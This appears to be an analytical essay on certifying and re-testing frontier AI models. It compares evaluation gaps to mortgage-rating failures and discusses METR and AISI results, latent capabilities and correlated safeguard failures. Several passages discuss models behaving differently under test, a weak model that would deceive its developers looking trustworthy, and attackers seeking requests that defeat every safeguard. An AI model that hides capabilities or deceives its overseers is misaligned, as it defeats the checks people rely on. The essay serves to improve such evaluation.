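Outside evaluators cannot test a model that a company uses only internally unless the company invites them in. Anthropic did that in the autumn of 2026, when it let METR examine how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.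 That is a legitimate worry, and the agreement let METR disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Still, like the investors who relied on a AAA rating, readers have to take the conclusions largely on trust, and no second evaluator can repeat the work.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would improve matters somewhat by requiring the independent verification organization (IVO) that assesses a very large developer to cover risks from internal use as well as from released models. Large developers would also send the Commerce Department a summary of their own assessment of those internal risks, normally every three months.

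### What later tests have found

METR's January revision is the clearest case of an evaluator going back to models it had already measured. METR first estimated o3's time horizon in April 2025 and GPT-5's in August 2025. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR staff begin each measurement by choosing a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop, and adjusting it on a small set of practice tasks. The model then attempts each of the main tasks six times. These tasks are mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people need for the tasks.

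For the revision, METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that would take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. It fixed or dropped tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. It also replaced its own testing software with Inspect, which AISI developed. These are some of the results:

| Model | Original time horizon (minutes) | January 2026 estimate (minutes) | Change |
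|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-4 (version 0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |

METR attributes the higher figures in the top rows mainly to the new tasks and random noise, so they don't prove that the first tests failed to bring out the models' full ability. Its side experiments on o3 support this explanation. On the old tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new. On the new tasks, it had a horizon of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new. The rise therefore came from the tasks, while the change of software made little difference or even lowered the result. All the new figures in the table except the last fell within METR's original margins of error, which for GPT-5 ran from 68 to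 281 minutes.

The reason an estimate changes may not matter much for a certificate. Suppose an auditor had certified in August 2025 that GPT-5's time horizon was under three hours. By January 2026, the best estimate was over three and a half hours. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in its statistical model had lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The full 20% cut would bring GPT-5 back under the limit, to about 171 minutes. GPT-5 could therefore have failed and then passed a single-threshold test within a few months, even though the model had not changed.

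The AISI studies are better evidence about elicitation, because they hold the model and the tasks fixed and change only how much work the model may do. Testers measure this work in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Until late 2025, extra tokens rarely changed the results much, so a modest limit was sensible. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security firm Irregular, found that this was no longer true for hacking. AISI let models released up to November 2025 use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million.

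AISI's usual limit had been 2.5 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared that limit with 50 million on the same hacking tasks, measuring time horizons at an 80% success rate. With the higher limit, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the strongest models' rose from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is less certain because it extends the curve beyond the data, since the longest task in the suite was 12 hours when AISI described it earlier in 2026. But the sixfold rise for one unchanged model is far bigger than anything in METR's table.

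However, this compared two budgets, not a test on release day with one some months later. It shows what a later tester with more money could have found, and it effectively corrects the estimates that AISI itself had published using the lower budget.

The gains also depend heavily on the subject. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five tests outside cybersecurity. The models attempted each task ten times and could submit many answers in each attempt. In half of the attempts, they were told whether an answer was right. Raising the usual limits increased scores by an average of 11.9 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, and by 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. The gain was 0.3 points on both HealthBench, a medical test, and SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test. It was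 1.3 points on TerminalBench, another programming test.

Scores on the two programming tests rose little because evaluators already let models use many tokens on them, up to about 16 million in one case. The usual limit on Humanity's Last Exam was 64,000. The value of re-testing therefore depends partly on how many tokens the original tester allowed. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it rests on 12 problems and has a margin of error of 11 points either way.

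On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models learned whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they didn't. Hackers usually find out whether an attempt worked, so the larger gains may be the realistic ones for hacking. Someone asking a model for a diagnosis gets no such feedback. All these scores were based on each run's best answer, even if the model later replaced it with a worse one. For most of the tests, the success rate was lower when only the first or last answer counted.

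*SWE-bench Verified*, from the research organization Epoch AI, records another re-test. The benchmark measures whether models can fix real faults in open-source software. On February 12, 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffolding, testing environments and token limits, then evaluated key models again. Performance improved "significantly", according to the changelog, which gives no figure. Because all three changed at once, the re-test doesn't show which one mattered. Epoch AI's default chart now leaves out results from the older version, which is a sensible way to retire superseded scores.

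Researchers outside the companies have also found, after release, that some models' safeguards were weaker than the developers had believed.

The evidence supports the view that new tests add information, most of all for hacking and other work in which a model can check its own progress. It doesn't include a case in which a later test overturned an auditor's certification that a model was safe. Better first tests would also leave less for later ones to find. AISI now tests at several budgets and is trying to find the smallest budget at which a model stops reaching harder tasks. If it succeeds, an auditor could at least state on the certificate whether the score was still rising when the test stopped.

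An auditor also learns almost nothing from rerunning a test if the model already completes nearly every task in it. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

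### How much a clean re-test is worth

Hopefully, most re-tests will find nothing alarming. How reassuring that is depends on what problems the test could have detected, as the following example shows with illustrative numbers.

Suppose that a certified model has a 20% chance of hiding a dangerous capability. If it does, each later round of testing finds the capability 40% of the time, independently of the other rounds. There are no false alarms. A model with a hidden capability then gets through three rounds with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%, while a model without one always gets through. After three clean rounds, the chance that the model is hiding something is:

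(0.20 × 0.216) / (0.20 × 0.216 + 0.80) = 5.1%

So three rounds cut the risk to about a quarter of what it was.

If no available method can detect half of such capabilities, a model with a hidden capability passes three rounds with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.216, or 60.8%. Using this figure instead of 21.6%, the probability that a model has a hidden capability after passing all three rounds is 13.2%. Further rounds barely help, because they can't reduce that probability below 11.1%.

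Suppose a mortgage rating also has a 20% chance of being badly wrong. Such errors come to light mostly in downturns, so assume the chance of discovering one in a year of rising house prices is only 3%. If one such year passes and no error is found, the chance that the rating is badly wrong falls from 20% to 19.5%.

| Clean rounds of testing, or quiet years | AI model, every capability findable | AI model, half invisible | Mortgage rating |
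|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 13.0% | 16.7% | 19.5% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 14.5% | 19.0% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 13.2% | 18.6% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 11.2% | 15.6% |

We learn more about an AI model from two rounds of testing than we learn about a mortgage rating's accuracy from ten years without a housing crash, even when the tests can't detect half of the model's capabilities. A crash would quickly show whether the rating was accurate, but investors would already be losing money. An AI tester can choose difficult conditions instead of waiting for them to occur.

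The example is weak because nobody knows the 40% or the half. A tester can check how often one method finds capabilities that another has already revealed, but nobody can count the capabilities that no method has revealed. Some could stay hidden if a model behaves differently under test, and evaluators who use similar methods may miss the same ones.

The rounds of testing also have to differ. If the second round uses the same scaffold and budget as the first, it will mostly miss the same things, and the estimate should hardly change. An auditor who reports three clean re-tests should say what changed between them. I would put more weight on one re-test with twenty times the budget than on three repeats of the original test.

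### Correcting the certificate before harm

A capability found in a test hasn't hurt anyone yet. Much of the early evidence against the mortgage ratings came from borrowers who had already stopped paying, so losses were going to follow. Whether an AI model's capability leads to a disaster depends on the developer's safeguards, the skill and patience of whoever wants to misuse it, and the target's defenses. These factors may delay harm long enough for the auditor and the developer to act.

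The same gap makes it harder to decide whether a certificate needs correcting. If a model's hacking horizon goes from 40 minutes to 4 hours on a re-test, the model can clearly do more than its certifier thought. But whether it is still safe enough depends on who can use it, what its safeguards block and how well potential victims protect themselves, and a capability score measures none of these.

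Money is a weak barrier to long attempts. With its limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive one. As the price of tokens falls, more people can afford long attempts, so a certificate can go out of date even if the model and the test stay the same. That is a good reason to give every certificate an expiry date, in addition to the conditions Brundage and colleagues want, under which a finding lapses once an assumption behind it fails.

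The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure for withdrawing a favorable finding. The grounds could be new information, a newly emerged capability or a material change to the model. An IVO that changes its mind has seven days to report it. The developer then has seven days to tell the IVO what it will do, and the IVO has seven more to judge whether that is enough. If the IVO sees an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. This would be much faster than S&P, which took about a year and a half to go from its first warning to its mass downgrades. But the deadlines start only when the IVO reaches its own conclusion, not when an outside researcher discovers a problem.

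The bill's reporting rules could weaken the procedure. Developers would have to publish the IVO's regular reports, with redactions, within 30 days, but not the supplementary reports that withdraw a finding. Customers might go on relying on a withdrawn finding, possibly until the next regular report, which could be six months away.

The other detail is that the government would have to revoke an IVO's license if models it had verified turned out to fall short of the standard. The IVO could defend itself by showing that it had reported the problem and that the developer had failed to fix it, but not if its own assessment was deficient. An IVO whose re-test exposed a mistake in its first test would therefore have to hand over evidence against itself, which gives it a reason not to look for mistakes. The bill also gives it a reason to keep its testing up to date, since it would lose its license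 if its methods became obsolete. Even so, it would be safer to protect an IVO that promptly reports its own honest mistakes.

Correcting the certificate is only useful if someone can then do something about the model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards, limit who uses it or switch it off. It can't do this to copies that others have downloaded from public weights. An emergency order under the bill would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them, but not a stranger who downloaded the weights last year. Models with public weights are the easiest for outsiders to keep and test again, but nobody can withdraw them when a test goes badly, so most of their testing has to come before release.

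### Who has to look again

Neither the White House accord nor California's law requires anyone to test a released model again. The FRONTIER Act comes closer, calling for "ongoing assessment" of very large developers. It would also let the Commerce Department order an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce an earlier finding or follow up on a serious incident. However, the IVO assesses the company's safety framework and practices, which may or may not include new capability tests on models already released, depending on federal minimum requirements and the methods in the IVO's approved plan.

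For now, a released model is re-tested only if someone chooses to do it. Computing costs alone shouldn't prevent this. AISI's main set of hacking exercises has 71 tasks, so five attempts at each, at $10 an attempt, would cost about $3,600 per model. Skilled staff are scarcer. METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation and warns that it may skip some releases entirely. Because new models keep arriving, an evaluator with limited capacity will usually choose to test the latest one rather than re-test an old one.

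AISI pays for its tests with public money. METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations and other work. METR checks whether a model had enough tokens to complete its tasks. But AISI's results show that what a test finds can depend on the token budget, and METR gets part of its token budget from the companies whose models it tests.

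## What later AI models reveal about earlier ones

Evaluators who only have time to test the newest model still learn about older ones from its results. Those results can show that an earlier model already had an ability that nobody had brought out, in which case the earlier model's certificate may need correcting. They can also show how fast abilities are growing, which helps a certifier prepare for the next model.

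### Strong reasoning from little training

In 2024 OpenAI's o1 showed that a model could do much better at mathematics and science by reasoning at length before it answered. OpenAI achieved this with large-scale training. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to get a similar result with much less training, starting from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an existing model whose weights Alibaba had made public.

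The researchers started with 59,029 questions and chose 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking generated reasoning for each question, and they trained Qwen to imitate that reasoning. The training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. They could also make the trained model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it would otherwise have stopped.

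| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH500 (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| After training on 1,000 examples | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| After training, with longer reasoning | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the rise in the first column is from 8 problems to 17. Still, an auditor who had certified in 2024 that Qwen could solve about a quarter of such problems would have been wrong by a factor of two within months. Asking Qwen each question more times would not have revealed this, at least if the auditor took the most common answer. When the researchers did this with 64 answers per question, the original Qwen still scored below the trained version.

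Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Qwen's original training included so much reasoning that the model already had the ability, and that their own training "just activates it". They used only 1,000 examples, and training on all 59,000 did not help much more, which supports their explanation. Only 53.6% of the solutions in the smaller set were correct, so Qwen was probably learning how to work through problems more than it was learning new mathematics.

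But Qwen was also learning from a stronger model, Gemini, which scored 60.0% on AIME 2024. Qwen scored only slightly lower after the training, so it may well have learned something from Gemini.

### Did the training create the ability?

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines training as eliciting a capability if it increases the likelihood of behavior the model could already reach, and as creating one if it expands what the model can reach.

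The usual way to tell these apart is to let the original model try many times. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then for that problem:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1%, a single attempt nearly always fails, but at least one of 256 attempts succeeds 92% of the time. Training that raises p from 1% to 50% looks like a new ability to a tester who allows one attempt, yet it raises pass@256 only from 92% to nearly 100%. A few failures also prove little. After ten failed attempts, a tester can be 95% confident only that p is below 26%, while 256 failures lower that limit to 1.2%.

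Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this test on models trained by reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt, but the original models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

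A model with that many tries might reach a correct answer by guessing, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The original model had produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found a similar pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-14B. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate with one attempt by 2.1 percentage points but lowered the rate with 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%.

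So reinforcement learning seems mostly to have made existing abilities reliable. However, Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning improved no matter how many attempts it was given, which suggests it had gained new abilities. Muennighoff and colleagues trained Qwen this way, so their result may partly reflect a new ability, although the model Yue and colleagues examined had learned from far more than the 1,000 examples used for Qwen.

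Reinforcement learning alone has trouble creating abilities because a model learns from differences in score between its attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, all get the same score and the model learns nothing. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed this by looking for problems at or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they gave the model worked reasoning for 20 such problems and then returned to reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

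There is also evidence that reinforcement learning can create abilities without a teacher. *KARL* (2026) describes a model trained for tasks that involve many actions. The trained model did better in two attempts than its original version did in sixteen. But sixteen attempts are too few to settle whether training created the ability, because the original models that Yue and colleagues tested often needed tens or hundreds to catch up with the trained ones.

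In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the answer depends on what the original model can already do. In experiments with three small models on artificial tasks, some versions could carry out every step of a solution but never combined the steps into a complete one. Reinforcement learning could fail to improve these versions, but a modest amount of training in combining the steps then made large gains possible.

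A certifier should worry about a model that can do every part of a dangerous task but never the whole. It will pass a test of the whole task, even if a little more training would let it do that task. The auditor could find this out by testing the parts separately, without waiting for a successor model.

If later training only elicited the ability, the original certificate was wrong about the model. If the training created it, the certificate may have been right but left out how easily someone could change the model. The distinction matters little in practice for a model with public weights, since anyone could repeat the 26 minutes of training. It matters more when a company keeps the weights private and doesn't let customers train the model.

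Auditors of models with public weights should try a small amount of extra training before they certify anything, but they can only use the methods and teachers available at the time. An auditor certifying Qwen2.5 at its release could not have used Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as a teacher, because it came out three months later, in December 2024.

### Smaller models and the flaws that Mythos found

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in operating systems and web browsers. That raised the question of whether existing models could have found them too.

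Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, gave eight small or cheap models the piece of code containing a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. All eight found the flaw, including a model that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Only one of the eight fully worked out a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, and another labeled that code robust.

A reader, Chase Brower, then gave one of these models the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. Fort followed up by running six models three times each on both versions. All six found the flaw in the original code every time, but only one recognized the repair every time. Three reported a flaw in the repaired code in every run, so their correct answers on the original code are almost worthless as evidence.

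The test was also much easier than the one Mythos faced, because Fort had already picked out the relevant code. Fort acknowledges this and does not claim that the small models could have found and exploited the flaws unaided. His company, AISLE, sells a system for finding such flaws that works with many models, so it benefits if people believe the system matters more than the model.

*Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* reports that Semgrep, which makes code-scanning products, tested models under conditions closer to those Mythos had. Without hints about where to look, even leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 failed to find these flaws. Vidoc Security, another vendor, used the same two models in a workflow that divided the code into chunks, and concluded that public models already had the capabilities Anthropic had pointed to.

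These results are compatible if the older models could recognize some of the flaws once a person or other software had narrowed the search. That would be a latent ability, though a much smaller one than Mythos had.

The same was true of turning the FreeBSD flaw into an attack. The full attack needed more than 1,000 bytes, but the flaw let an attacker send only about 304 at a time. Mythos split the attack across 15 requests. None of the small models proposed this, although several suggested other approaches, which Fort did not test. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic write that they were most concerned that Mythos could both build the pieces of an attack and combine them into a complete one. Earlier models could already build some of the pieces, so an auditor who tested only complete attacks would have had less warning than one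 who also tested the pieces.

### What a trend can warn of

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Most of the benchmarks measured the ability to exploit known flaws. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The trend was little more than a year old, so a seven-month lead was a large surprise.

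The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In May 2026, 21 major organizations reported 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used piece of software that other AI tools had already checked. The increase may mainly reflect a larger search than anyone had paid for before.

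METR's time horizons give a longer record. In the original data, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. A certifier using the old rate would have expected the best model a year later to handle tasks about 3.3 times as long, while the new rate implies tasks about 10 times as long.

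Even forecasters who knew this record well underestimated later progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with 40 hours as the 80th percentile. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, more than twice the previous best. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, raised the forecast to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

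In November, Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks. That is close to the forecast Cotra abandoned and far below the one that replaced it, though the tasks have changed too much for a fair comparison. The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a margin of error running from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it was not a firm basis for a new forecast.

A certifier faces two further problems in predicting when models will cross a particular threshold. ErnestScribbler calculated that one plausible kind of systematic error in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the current pace. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes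 to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases, so a steady doubling time doesn't mean steady progress in ability.

The trend also depends on the kind of work, so extrapolating it can overstate future capabilities as well as understate them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

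The pace could change again if AI speeds up the research that produces the next models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who are professional AI forecasters, called AI's contribution "very unexpected" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and shortened their forecasts. A certifier should therefore treat the current doubling time as a rough guide for months rather than years.

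### Model generations and mortgage vintages

A vintage is all the mortgages or securities issued in the same year. The agencies rated the 2006 vintage largely on the record of earlier ones, whose borrowers had enjoyed rising house prices. A borrower who loses a job while prices are rising can usually sell the house or take out a new loan, so the trouble never shows up as a default. Roughly:

default rate = share of borrowers in trouble × share of those who can't sell or refinance

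Suppose that 10% of borrowers get into trouble and that only a tenth of them are stuck while prices rise. The default rate is 1%. Lenders then relax their standards, and twice as many borrowers get into trouble. The default rate is now 2%, which still looks harmless. But if prices fall and 80% of those in trouble are stuck, the default rate is 16%. The record from the good years reflected house prices as much as the loans, and it concealed most of the damage from worse lending. (These numbers are illustrative, but the AAA securities of 2006 to 2008 did lose many times as much as those of 2003 to 2005.)

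AI certifiers have an advantage over rating agencies because they can test the new model itself. A rating agency could read the new borrowers' files, but it had to use earlier borrowers to estimate how many would default. The record of AI capabilities is also alarming rather than reassuring. METR's figures give no reason to think the next model will be harmless, and the main danger is that certifiers will expect a dangerous ability to appear later than it does.

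A certifier faces the same danger as the rating agencies did in 2006 if it relies on earlier models to decide how to test a new one that differs in kind. The UK AI Security Institute's old token limit for hacking tests suited earlier models but not newer ones, much as S&P's interpretation of credit scores had suited earlier borrowers.

A change in training method is a good reason to suspect that a new model differs in kind from earlier ones. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easy to apply. An average across all subjects would have hidden much of it.

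The closest parallel with 2006 arises when a certifier takes the good behavior of several generations of models as evidence that the next, much stronger one will also behave well. A weak model that would deceive its developers if it could get away with it may never have had a real chance, so its record looks the same as a trustworthy model's. Its weakness hides the problem, as rising house prices hid the problem with bad loans. More generations of weak models don't help much, for the same reason that more loans from the boom years didn't help the rating agencies.

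A certifier can still reasonably give the record some weight. Successive models from one company often share data, training methods and staff, so good behavior may carry over, and evaluators are more likely to notice a change if each step is small. This argument is fairly strong for a modest upgrade but much weaker for a model that can work unsupervised for days when its predecessors could manage only an hour, because the earlier models never had the same opportunities. Before counting their good behavior as evidence, the certifier should ask whether they could have caused serious harm if they had tried.

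## Failures that occur together

The grade of a CDO tranche can collapse even if the loans behind it are no worse than anyone expected. Coval and colleagues demonstrated this with their simulated second-level CDO, which draws on the BBB− tranches of 40 pools of bonds. Starting from a 5% chance of default over five years and a default correlation of 0.20 within each pool, they changed one number at a time and graded the tranches again:

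| Tranche | Base case | Correlation 0.40 | Correlation 0.60 | Correlation 0.80 | Default chance 7.5% | Default chance 10% | Default chance 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pools, senior | AAA | A+ | BBB− | BB | AAA | A+ | BBB− |
| Original pools, middle | BBB− | BB− | B+ | B+ | B+ | CCC | CC |
| Second-level CDO, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AA+ | AAA | AAA | B− |
| Second-level CDO, middle | AAA | B+ | C | CC | BBB− | below the scale | below the scale |

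The middle tranche of the second-level CDO, in the bottom row, changes the most. At a correlation of 0.60, it loses 25% of its expected payoff and drops from AAA to C, although the average loss on the bonds is unchanged. If the bonds' chance of default rises to 10%, the tranche loses half of its expected payoff. Even a rise to 7.5%, which lowers the bonds only from BB+ to BB−, takes the tranche from AAA to BBB−. A small error in an agency's assessment of the bonds could therefore cause a large error in its rating of a security two steps removed from them.

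The senior tranche of the second-level CDO looks much safer, but the simulation keeps the 40 pools independent in every column, so it leaves out the error that made the real CDOs fail. If the pools instead all did well or badly together, the middle tranche would fail about as often as the BBB− tranches inside it, or 2.07% of the time. Fitch's figures imply a rate of about 0.1% for AAA bonds over the same five years.

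(The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. Under the industry's standard model, a pool of 100 such bonds with a correlation of 0.20 should get through five years without any defaults at least one time in seven. The published figures give about one time in 40, which suggests that the simulated bonds were less closely linked than the stated correlation implies.)

### What pooling leaves behind

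Suppose 2% of borrowers default in an ordinary year and 20% in a housing crash. In a pool of ten loans, there is about an 11% chance that nobody defaults even in a crash. In a pool of 5,000 loans, the default rate will be very close to 2% in an ordinary year and 20% in a crash. The larger pool evens out the effects of illness, divorce and other misfortunes that strike one household at a time, but it doesn't change the chance of a crash.

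A tranche that can absorb defaults by 12% of such a pool is safe in every ordinary year and takes losses in every crash. Coval and colleagues compare this to a bet on the whole economy. A corporate bond with the same rating might fail in any year because of the company's own bad luck, and an investor can reduce this risk by holding many such bonds. Holding many tranches helps much less, because they tend to fail in the same year. A rating doesn't show when losses are likely, so the bond and the tranche look equally safe.

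The agencies made this worse by rewarding diversification. They gave better ratings to subprime deals that mixed loans from different parts of the country, according to Cordell and colleagues. That made each deal safer in a regional slump, but it also made the deals more alike. A pool of Californian loans and a pool of Northeastern loans would have had different risks, but pools that all held loans from everywhere had the same risk. The agencies nevertheless treated a CDO as more diversified if its bonds came from different dealers.

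CDOs also reused the same BBB subprime bonds, nearly seven times each on average. Cordell and colleagues believe this raised the correlation further, but it probably mattered less than the similarity between the bonds. If the bonds had been spread evenly over the 727 CDOs, two CDOs would have shared fewer than one bond on average. CDOs from the same year must have shared more, but even two that shared none held bonds with nearly the same risk.

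### When two safeguards fail together

AI developers also try to build something reliable out of imperfect parts. A dangerous request might have to get past the model's training to refuse it and then past a filter on the model's output. If each safeguard fails 10% of the time, the chance that both fail is:

chance that both fail = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Rearranging the formula for default correlation gives the chance that two safeguards both fail as p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is the chance that a given safeguard fails and ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each safeguard fails 10% of the time, they fail together 1% of the time when their failures are independent and 3.7% of the time when the correlation is 0.3. When the correlation is 1, they fail together 10% of the time, so the second safeguard adds no protection. A certifier who assumed independence when the correlation was really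 0.3 would underestimate the risk of both failing almost fourfold.

Two safeguards will rarely have the same failure rate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the general formula:

chance that both fail = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If one safeguard fails on 10% of requests and another on 5%, both fail on 0.5% of requests when the failures are independent. The joint failure rate can be at most 5%, which happens when every request that defeats the better safeguard also defeats the worse one. The worse safeguard then adds no protection, even though the correlation between the failures is only 0.69, which an auditor could mistake for partial overlap.

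With three safeguards, the correlation between each pair is no longer enough to determine how often all three fail together. Suppose each fails 10% of the time and any two fail together 3.7% of the time. All three could then fail together anywhere from 0% to 3.7% of the time. If the safeguards failed independently, all three would fail together 0.1% of the time.

An auditor can avoid this problem by testing the safeguards together and counting how many requests get past all of them. If two safeguards each fail on 10% of requests, about 5 out of 500 requests should get past both when the failures are independent, and 18 or 19 when their correlation is 0.3. No rating agency could run such a test on mortgages. But the result applies only to requests like those tested. An attacker will keep looking for an unusual request that defeats every safeguard, whereas borrowers had no reason to look for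 ways to default together.

### Copies of one model

Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each use an AI system with a 1% chance of a serious failure in any given year. The systems will average ten failures a year, whether or not their failures are correlated. If they fail independently, most years will have between 4 and 16 failures. If they are copies that always fail together, all 1,000 will fail in about one year out of 100, and none will fail in the other years. A certifier who examined only one hospital's system would reach the same verdict in both cases.

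Real copies of a model don't always fail together, because they receive different inputs and generate their text partly at random. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports how strongly their errors were correlated in simulated markets where copies of a model answered 50 questions each. The correlation averaged 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for a Llama model to 0.83 for a Mistral model. At 0.68, ten copies provide about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% for one copy working alone.

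Research on rough numerical estimates helps explain how copies of a model can give different answers and still share most of their errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that repeated runs of one model vary almost independently around that model's average answer to a question, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. Averaging many runs therefore removes this variation but not the model's own error on the question, which affects every run just as a crash affects every loan in a pool.

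Developers also run copies of a model in teams, where one copy could in principle catch another's mistakes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams whose agents all ran on the same model. In one task, a manager and eight programmers built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They worked from 400 patient records, and the researchers tested the software on another 100. The agents' instructions were to build software that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No software could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between patient safety and lower costs.

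The researchers ran most setups about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for software built by teams than for software built by a single agent. The gap was about 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. The models ranked differently on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A certifier could not have predicted a team's behavior from tests of one agent or from the same team's behavior on another task.

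Srinivasan and colleagues did not find that the copies were all making the same mistake, and they weren't looking for that. They found diffusion of responsibility: agents kept to their own part of the job, and often nobody checked whether the finished software was safe. Averaged over the models, single agents had a 24-point advantage on the sepsis task. It shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole system, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. (This explanation worked less well for the news task, where it held up consistently only for Opus 4.7.)

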